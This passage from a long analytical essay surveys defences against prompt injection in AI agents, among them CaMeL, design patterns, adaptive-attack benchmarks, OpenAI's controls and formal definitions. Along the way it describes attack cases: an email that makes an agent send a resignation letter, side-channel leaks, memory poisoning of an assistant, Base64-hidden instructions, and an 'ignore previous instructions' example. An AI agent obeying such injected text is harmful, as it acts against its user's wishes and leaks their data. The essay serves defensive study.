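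The readers' list works the same way. If a document's label allows only company staff to read it, a policy can block sending it to an outsider, even when the plan includes that step.

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks, such as paying bills and posting messages, and 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. In another team's tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input.

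### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL protects actions and data, but not the accuracy of what the user reads. An email containing injected instructions can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the user may act on it. CaMeL's stated scope excludes this problem.

CaMeL also has side channels, through which secrets can escape as a side effect of the system's work, as with Spectre. For example, a plan might load a page from an outside website only if a private file mentions a merger. The website's owner could then tell from the visit that the file mentions one, although the agent sent none of its text. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of which relied on errors the attacker triggered.

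The labels can be wrong from the start. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if the user pastes in text from a malicious page, the privileged model reads the attacker's words as part of the request. Labels can also get lost between agents, since a second agent can use the first agent's labels only if the first agent sends them with its messages. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that spread from one agent to another, starting, for example, from text in a database.

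Someone also has to write and update the policies. A strict policy produces many requests for approval, and Willison fears that users will start approving everything, which is how push bombing defeats login prompts. He says he would struggle with such policies himself, despite two decades in application security.

Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design at all, because text from a stranger has to influence what the assistant does. For example, a user might want an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user. Narisetty and colleagues say there is no principled account of which such tasks can be made secure, and call this the deepest open problem in the area.

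### Simpler designs that do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead what more limited agents could do safely. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. MISRA C similarly forbids `malloc` and `free` instead of relying on programmers to use them correctly.

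The paper describes six patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Requests that aren't on the menu | Nothing through outside data, because the model reads none |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything | Changing course in response to what it reads | Alter the content of a planned email |
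| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Plans that depend on reading the text | Alter the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads anything | Steps that the program didn't anticipate | Alter the data that passes between steps |
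| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details that might have improved the reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

Map-reduce closely resembles site isolation, with one model for each document instead of one process for each website. In David C's recruitment example, a separate model could read each CV and return only a score. A line hidden in one CV could raise that applicant's score but couldn't lower anyone else's.

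Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare plan-then-execute to control-flow integrity, and both are vulnerable to data-only attacks. For example, if an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient but can change what the email says.

The paper's example of a file assistant is closer to return-oriented programming, which builds an attack out of a program's own code. The assistant commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

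How much function an agent loses to a restriction depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because the user, not the sender of an email, should decide what it does. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it can't see its query results, it can't tell whether they answer the question. These judgements come from ten case studies done on paper, which don't measure how many tasks each design would complete.

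### Lowering a model's privileges

The simplest restriction, recommended by David C, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This applies Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy to language models.

Narisetty and colleagues connect such designs to Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. Under one of Biba's rules, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and under another, it can't change anything above its own level.

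Such rules can get in the way of ordinary requests. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the inbox and then pay a bill whose details the user supplies. Once the model has read the inbox, it has only a stranger's privileges and can't make the payment. The software can start a second copy of the model, which hasn't read the inbox, to pay the bill. But if the amount and account number are in an email, the second copy would have to use untrusted data too, so the user would need to check those details.

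An auditor could test this rule by listing the tools that remain available after the model reads outside text. It is harder to determine whose text the model has read, because a web page may contain comments from hundreds of people, and a colleague may forward an email from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to assign text to a source. The deployed version of FIDES, one of those systems, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would break more tasks.

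No one has published a success rate for the rule itself to compare with these systems' results. RTBAS, a system that blocks tool calls based on labels on the data, reduces an agent's usefulness by only about 2%, according to its designers. It uses a model for part of its screening, so the rule alone might perform differently.

### Agents as customer-service workers

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows from the way companies handle deception of their staff. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to get one, and the company can't expect the worker to notice every time, so it uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. A bank's daily limit on payments to new accounts follows the same reasoning.

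OpenAI decides where an agent needs limits by looking for pairs of *sources* and *sinks*. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending data to someone else. An attack needs both. In EchoLeak, the source was a stranger's email and the sink was an image address that could carry confidential data out of the company.

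Most attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI sees are attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says its training makes the model refuse in most of the cases it knows about. For the rest, it uses a control called Safe Url, designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

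Showing users the information that would be sent is better than a bare confirmation button because they can check it before approving. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant compromised by prompt injection could encode secrets in characters that don't appear on the screen, which even a careful user might overlook.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches a leak or interrupts a harmless task. The only success rate in its post is for an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI says products that try to screen out malicious text don't usually catch such well-developed attacks, because doing so is as hard as detecting a lie.

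*MATRA* (2026), a case study of the risks of an AI agent called OpenClaw, independently supports the general approach, though it did not test OpenAI's products. It concludes that limits on tools and network access are more effective than input filters, but it also found that no single limit was enough. A sandbox, which confines the commands an agent runs, stopped data from leaving through those commands. Data could still leave in messages or through formatted text that the recipient's software displays. A company that adopts OpenAI's method therefore has to find every sink and control each one.

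### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most of these designs first did well against fixed lists of attacks, as did the filters that later failed. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, one of these designs, could be beaten by an attack adapted to it. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values, and ordinary software enforces them. The attack tried to get the model to loosen the rules.

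Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases against the undefended agent and 4.2% against Progent. The adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6%, which is encouraging for Progent, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording they used to persuade the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to obey. They used a small model and only eight tasks from each of three areas, and in one area no attack succeeded even without a defence. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company bases its security tools on this type of design.

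*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. An attacking model had six rounds to improve each injection, with only the injection's success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and older models, these adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence. Against the detector PIGuard, they succeeded 28% of the time on the same model, up from zero for the fixed attack. Against CaMeL, they succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models.

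The benefit was much smaller on a model that already resisted injection. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, and CaMeL reduced that to 0.5%. It also reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 70% to 40%. Few companies would accept that loss for a shopping assistant, though a bank might for an agent that makes large payments. An attacker with more resources could also succeed more than 1.8% of the time against the undefended model, while CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

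Designs that rely on a model's judgement at some stage seem to offer less protection. One, DRIFT, asks a language model whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. On three models, the adapted attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed ones, with a success rate of 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, uses a model to reconstruct where data came from. In its designers' own tests, between 21% and 25% of adapted attacks succeeded.

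Ma and colleagues also found that an agent is easier to hijack when the user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list than when the user names the action and its details. On GPT-4o-mini, three filters that looked strong against the fixed attack let through 46–54% of adapted attacks on these open-ended requests. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which some of the same researchers designed) kept the rate at 11% or lower for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT did this partly by limiting the agent to tools that only read data, which left it unable to do the job on many open-ended tasks.

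### The cost in lost function

The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed with and without a defence. Ranges cover the different models in each test.

| Design | Test | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL | Its designers' test, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues, no attack | 63–89% | 26–53% |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, under attack | 45% | 27% |
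| CaMeL | AgentDyn, no attack | 10–60% | 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, no attack | 10–60% | 3–25% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, no attack | 10–60% | 12–37% |

The CaMeL paper reported a loss of 7 percentage points, while Ma and colleagues measured losses of 25 to 51 points. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. The CaMeL paper's figures come from o3, a strong reasoning model, while several of the models in the later tests were small and may have struggled to write a correct program. This part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

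CaMeL failed the tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) for a different reason. Its planner can't read the text that determines the next step, so a cleverer planner would not help much. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, while all 60 of its own tasks do. Each of the 60 also includes at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models, and no attack succeeded against it.

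Real work probably falls somewhere between AgentDojo, which has too few tasks of this kind, and AgentDyn, which has only such tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking users for confirmation, although CaMeL is supposed to handle some of these cases by asking for it. They built DRIFT, which did best of the architectural designs but still lost much of its function.

They think training may be the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign completed 55% of their tasks and let through 9% of attacks. But they tested it with a fixed attack, and it had already failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

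ROPE may offer a better balance. It allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the value to the user. It let through at most 4.4% of the adapted attacks on AgentDojo tasks. Ma and colleagues report a loss of no more than 7 points on their three main models, but their results for a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, show a loss of about 16 points. Some of ROPE's designers ran the test, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on those figures.

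Earlier remedies mostly required extra time, memory or money, but programs still did their jobs. Site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13%, and newer processors reduced the overhead of Linux's protections against speculative attacks to under 3%. Programmers need more effort to use Rust at first, but users of the finished program lose nothing. CaMeL similarly requires extra tokens, which a company can pay for. The 15-fold increase in model calls that Narisetty and colleagues measured for Progent would be harder to sustain in a busy service.

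When an agent can no longer do a task, that is a different kind of loss, and the nearest earlier examples are small by comparison. Browser developers temporarily removed precise clocks and shared memory after Spectre, but this affected a few specialised web pages. Passkeys exclude some people and devices, but customers who can use them reach the same accounts as before. Only MISRA C's ban on `malloc` restricts what developers can build in a similar way, and it suits software with a narrow, predictable job. Restrictions on agents probably suit the same kind of job. A company can use a fixed menu or a fixed plan for an assistant that handles refunds, but not for one that customers expect to do anything they ask.

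### How far the designs have spread

OpenAI has already put its controls in commercial products. Safe Url checks links that ChatGPT opens, pages and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for permission.

There is less evidence that companies use the stricter designs. Li and colleagues surveyed recent papers at leading AI and security conferences and found that 79% of the work concerned defences, but they considered almost none of those defences ready for use. Their survey covered research, not what companies have built privately. Companies may also use a simple action selector without describing it as a defence against prompt injection, since it looks much like an ordinary customer-service menu.

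Some designs are also harder to install than others. Progent and FORGE, which both check actions against written rules, can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues therefore consider the problem of adding protection to existing agents solved, at least in prototypes. CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent around its interpreter. A company with a working assistant can add a check on outgoing data much sooner than it could finish that rewrite, and its customers will notice the check only when it blocks something.

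## Where do the comparisons with prompt injection break down?

Prompt injection is similar enough to phishing, speculative execution and memory-unsafe code that designers have borrowed remedies from all three, but each comparison fails somewhere. Attackers can deceive a language model much as they deceive a person, but with a model they can practice on an identical copy first. A Spectre attack only leaks data, while a prompt injection can also make a system take actions. Memory safety has an exact definition, but whether text counts as an instruction or as data depends on what the user wants.

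### Is prompt injection a kind of scam?

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found in its own testing. A malicious email contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the letter. OpenAI concluded that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

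The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with phishing misleading. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and employers can train people to do better. Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work, so OpenAI has to find the fix. Equating the two, it says, shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

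The objection is right about the cause, since no human judgement fails when an agent obeys an email its user has never read. It is weaker on training, which barely reduced clicks in the San Diego trial. The comparison also doesn't have to shift responsibility to users, because the most effective response to phishing, the passkey, took the decision away from them. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in March 2026, when it compared agents to customer-service workers whose employer limits the refunds they can give.

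Still, The Decoder's suspicion has some basis. OpenAI ends its December post with much the same advice to users as it gives in its general guide to prompt injection, so it is asking them to restrict a product that it sells as general-purpose.

Prompt injections increasingly resemble scams. OpenAI published an example that outside researchers had reported in 2025. It might fool a busy employee too, since it reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists plausible tasks. Further down, it claims that the assistant has "full authorization" to process employee profiles.

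Other attacks would not work as scams, because a person couldn't read them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the attacker hides an instruction in a web page's code or writes it in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters, and a model may understand both. A phishing email has to be legible to its victim, so an alert colleague can also read it and report it, whereas a user may see no sign of a hidden injection.

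### What a worker has that a model lacks

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. Almost any worker would refuse, which Schneier and Raghavan credit to three layers of defence: instincts about risk, social experience such as remembering who has cheated, and workplace procedures. People also tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, and a worker who isn't sure can ask the boss. A worker who hands over the cash may also lose their job, and a model doesn't have that reason to be careful.

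Schneier and Raghavan attribute models' overconfidence to training choices and their failure to pause to poor engineering, so developers could presumably improve both. They recommend that a drive-through agent handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager. That suits a narrow job, but a general assistant might refer so many requests to its user that the user would start approving everything, as Willison fears with CaMeL.

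Memory is harder to give an agent safely. People who remember a swindler are better protected next time, but an agent's memory also gives attackers a place to leave instructions. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on the long-term memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Once the assistant has saved an attacker's rule, it may treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

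The essay is less consistent about whether a fix is possible. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but later write that they don't know whether someone could build a model immune to it. The second statement fits the evidence better. They also give no measurements to support their claim that models are "far more gullible than people", and they concede that people fall for astonishing things. For example, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

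### Are models more gullible than people?

Two studies directly compared how easily people and agents are misled by *dark patterns*, which are website designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-selected delivery upgrade. Dark patterns aren't prompt injections, because the site's owner builds them into the page and they needn't contain an instruction.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents against dark patterns in 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from real websites. On the generated tasks, the dark patterns worked on agents in 60–79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. On the real sites, they worked on agents in 55–71% of attempts and on people in 33%. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every generated task, so the dark patterns caused the failures.

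The gap between people and agents depended on the trick. Claims that a product was popular misled people 18% of the time and agents 60–94% of the time. Sneaking extras into an order worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on the best agent. The generated tasks were a little unfair to agents because the researchers used an agent's results to make the tricks harder, though only for one round.

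Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *SusBench*. They added dark patterns to 55 live shopping and service websites and tested 29 people and five agents on them. Both groups avoided pre-selected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but they avoided more obvious tricks, including the fake signs of popularity that had fooled Cuvin's agents, more than 85% of the time. The two teams probably built these tricks differently, in which case the result would depend on details of the page.

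OpenAI hopes that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person, but Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning tended to make agents easier to mislead. The falling injection rates of 2026 support OpenAI's hope, but they come from newer models and a different kind of attack. Nobody has shown that models are generally more gullible than people.

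### One model in many places

Even if a model and a person were equally gullible, many copies of one model would fail differently from many people. Suppose an attacker sends the same message to 100 companies, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it. If each company relies on a different person and their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody falls for it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If all 100 use the same assistant in the same way, and a given message fools either every copy or none, that chance rises to 98%, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 companies fall for it.

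| | Average number of victims | Chance of no victims | Chance that all 100 are victims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 different people | 2 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 100 identical assistants | 2 | 98% | 2% |

The average loss is the same, but the second arrangement has a 2% chance of disaster. Real assistants fall between these extremes, because models choose some words at random and users ask for different things. Assistants may still fail together more than people do. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research that which weaknesses a model has depends more on its family and training than on its capability. An auditor who examines one company at a time could pass all 100 without noticing that they share a weakness.

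Attackers can also test prompt injections in private. To improve a phishing email, an attacker has to send it to people, and one of them may report it within minutes. With an assistant, the attacker can instead open an account, try thousands of versions on the same model, and send the target only the best. The supplier might notice tests run on its own servers, but not those run on an openly available model that the attacker has downloaded.

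OpenAI's automated attacker, like those that Nasr and colleagues used, refines its injections by trial and error, but it practises on a simulator that also returns the agent's reasoning. OpenAI considers this an advantage over outsiders, who don't see that reasoning.

The supplier can also retrain the model once and replace every copy, which no employer can do with its staff. OpenAI trained the Atlas agent against the newly found attacks and sent the new version to all users. According to The Decoder, the agent now detects the resignation email and asks the user what to do. But a retrained model may behave differently in other ways, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

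### Spectre leaks data but sends no email

The comparison with speculative execution has produced some exact results. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies to agents a test that researchers developed for Spectre and Meltdown. The test, called *relative security*, compares a program's speculative run with an ordinary run, in which instructions execute in order and without guesses. The program passes if speculation reveals nothing that the ordinary run wouldn't. A rule against revealing anything would reject useful software, because many programs reveal some information on purpose.

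Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects "send your calendar" learns nothing that a genuine meeting request wouldn't have revealed, so Dongol counts this as secure even though the model obeyed the attacker. If the injection also gets the agent to send a password reset code, the agent fails, because the reference agent would never send one.

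Spectre defences also suggest a control for agents, but it has to act earlier. A fence can stop speculation just before code that might leak data, because the attacker relies on code already in the program. An injected message can add a new leaking action, and the model might take it at any time after reading the message. The system therefore has to withdraw the agent's dangerous tools no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. If it waits until just before the agent reads a secret, an injected message can still make the agent send out private data already in its memory.

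Dongol showed with computer-checked proofs that a fence that permanently removes the tools at the first untrusted read makes any fixed plan relatively secure. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also doesn't measure usefulness. An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it could no longer do so, and an agent that blocked every action would count as relatively secure.

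Dongol's results cover only leaks, and the comparison between Spectre and prompt injection doesn't extend beyond them. Spectre can't change the victim's data, so a test for leaks covers its direct harm. Prompt injection can also make an agent take harmful actions. The resignation letter, for example, might reveal no secret, but someone could still lose their job over it. Evaluators can limit a leak to a certain number of bits per second, but slowing down a fraudulent payment doesn't reduce the harm.

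The other difference is that a processor always has an ordinary run to compare with, because its manual specifies what each instruction should do. An agent has one only if its plan is fixed before it reads any untrusted text. In many flexible assistants, the model decides each step after reading the last result, so there is no ordinary run to compare with, and Dongol excludes such agents for that reason. Relative security therefore works best for agents whose jobs were already the easiest to restrict.

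### When is a sentence an instruction?

Memory safety doesn't need a reference run. For a program that reads or writes one byte through a pointer to some object, the rule is:

```
safe = the object is still allocated
       AND start of object ≤ address < start of object + size
```

A compiler can build a program so that it always follows this rule, and hardware such as CHERI can check each memory access. Whether an access follows the rule doesn't depend on what the program is for or who runs it.

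A similar rule for language models would be to obey instructions and treat everything else as data. But a sentence can't always be identified as an instruction or data from its words alone. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is data if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

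Suppose a user says, "do what this email asks", and the email asks the recipient to book a room for Tuesday and send next year's budget to an outside address. Taken literally, the user's instruction authorises both actions. But the user may have read only the first line, and the same text could come from a colleague who needs the budget or from a criminal who has taken over that colleague's account.

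No filter can resolve this by inspecting the email more carefully, because the missing information is outside the email: what the user meant, who sent the message, and what company policy allows. Some of it may not exist yet if the user hasn't thought about the budget. SQL avoids the problem because its grammar fixes the command before a customer types anything.

### Attempts at a definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to put this context into a definition. They require four things of an agent:

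- Its overall course must serve a task that the user is allowed to set.
- Each action must serve that task.
- Its instructions must come from authorised sources.
- Data must flow only where permissions allow.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes the same four properties as the core of a definition for agent benchmarks. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection using two of them:

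```
injection = the instruction came from an unauthorised source
            AND the resulting action does not serve the user's task
```

This definition handles some cases that simpler ones get wrong. If a user tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthorised source but serves the task, so it isn't an injection. If an email tells a summarising agent to send customer data to a stranger, that instruction is an injection because it comes from an unauthorised source and doesn't serve the task.

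The definition is less helpful when the user says "do what this email asks". If the task is whatever the email asks, sending the budget serves the task and doesn't count as an injection. If the task is what the user had in mind, some part of the system has to work out what that was. The difficult part is now deciding what serves a task, rather than what an instruction is.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge this. They assign such questions to *oracle functions*, which specify what a perfect checker would need to know, even if nobody can build one. They suggest that formal rules or a language model judge could approximate the answers in practice. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can also inject prompts into a model used for screening.

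The formal version also conflicts with one of the paper's examples, in which a recipe site tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to charge. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But their formula accepts an unauthorised source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the payment unless the separate rule on data flows blocked it. Checking each sensitive detail of an action separately might fix this. ROPE does roughly that when it traces a payment's recipient back to the user.

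Dongol's approach compares what two agents reveal, so it needs no general definition of an instruction. Definitions are therefore possible for some agents and some harms, but nobody has yet produced a rule that covers a general assistant and that ordinary software can check.

### The number of possible attacks

Without such a rule, developers have to rely partly on examples of attacks, and they can't list them all. There are also too many possible texts to test. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that if a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible texts of 50 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

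The number of possible inputs alone doesn't separate prompt injection from memory errors, though. A C program that reads 50 bytes has 256^50 possible inputs, or about 10^120, which is also far too many to test. A bounds check works for all of them because it checks where the program writes, so it doesn't need to recognise hostile inputs. The large number of inputs is a reason not to rely on lists of attacks, but it doesn't prove that a general fix is impossible.

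Most possible texts are also useless to an attacker. In two public competitions, only about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded, even though people had written them as attacks. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful injections rely on six basic methods, alone or in combination. An attacker can, for example, disguise where the text came from, invent a reason to comply, or make the instruction hard for an inspector to read.

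Damianakis and Psounis tested their scheme on thousands of records from a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. Attackers in one competition favoured methods that common benchmarks underrepresent, so testers can use the scheme to find methods they have missed. The researchers present the six classes as a hypothesis and expect to revise them.

### The case for an old family

Narisetty and colleagues take the opposite view and regard prompt injection as the newest member of an old class of vulnerabilities, in which one channel carries both commands and data. They cite telephone networks, which, before computers were common, sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Callers could forge the tones until the industry moved the signals to a separate channel. In their summary, the vulnerabilities of this class that have been fixed were fixed by changing the system's structure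 rather than by detecting attacks.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) similarly groups prompt injection with SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and the confused deputy, using the corresponding CWE entries. It also notes that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed predictable processing and clear trust boundaries, which language models don't provide.

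Comparing prompt injection with telephone signalling and SQL injection leads to good advice, since the strongest defences for agents also put their controls outside the model. The older fixes worked, though, because instructions and data could be separated with little loss to users. Callers didn't need to route calls by voice, and customers' names didn't need to act as database queries. But people who delegate their email often want a message to influence what the assistant does, and CaMeL's strict separation fails on tasks of that kind.

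### Four conditions for a strong remedy

The differences come down to four conditions that make a vulnerability class easier to control and its controls easier to audit:

- **Definable boundary:** a rule states exactly what an attacker must not be able to do.
- **Enforceable outside the component:** something other than the person, processor, code or model at fault can apply the rule.
- **Stable behaviour:** a test result still holds for the next input and after the next update.
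- **Bounded harm:** the defender can limit in advance what a successful attack achieves.

The entries below are judgements made for this comparison. By these judgements, prompt injection most resembles phishing, even though prompt injection has a technical cause. An agent's builder can do the most about the bounded harm condition, by deciding what data and tools to connect to the agent.

| Condition | Phishing | Speculative execution | Memory-unsafe code | Prompt injection |
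|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definable boundary | Yes for logins, where the site's address must match; no for a plausible request | Yes, by comparison with the ordinary run | Yes, for each access to memory | Only for fixed plans and listed permissions; no for "do what this email asks" |
| Enforceable outside the component | Yes for logins, by the browser and passkey; partly for payments | Partly, by operating systems and browsers that keep secrets out of reach | Yes, by a safe language's compiler or by hardware | Yes for many actions; no for the accuracy of what the model writes |
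| Stable behaviour | No, because click rates vary greatly with the email | Mostly, for one chip and set of updates, though makers keep much of the design secret | Yes in a safe language; no in C, which leaves the result of an error undefined | No, because results vary with the wording, the task and each retraining |
| Bounded harm | Partly, through payment limits and restricted accounts | Partly, because the attack only reads data, but a stolen key may open much more | No, unless something else confines the program, because an attacker may take control of it | Only as far as the builder restricts data and tools |
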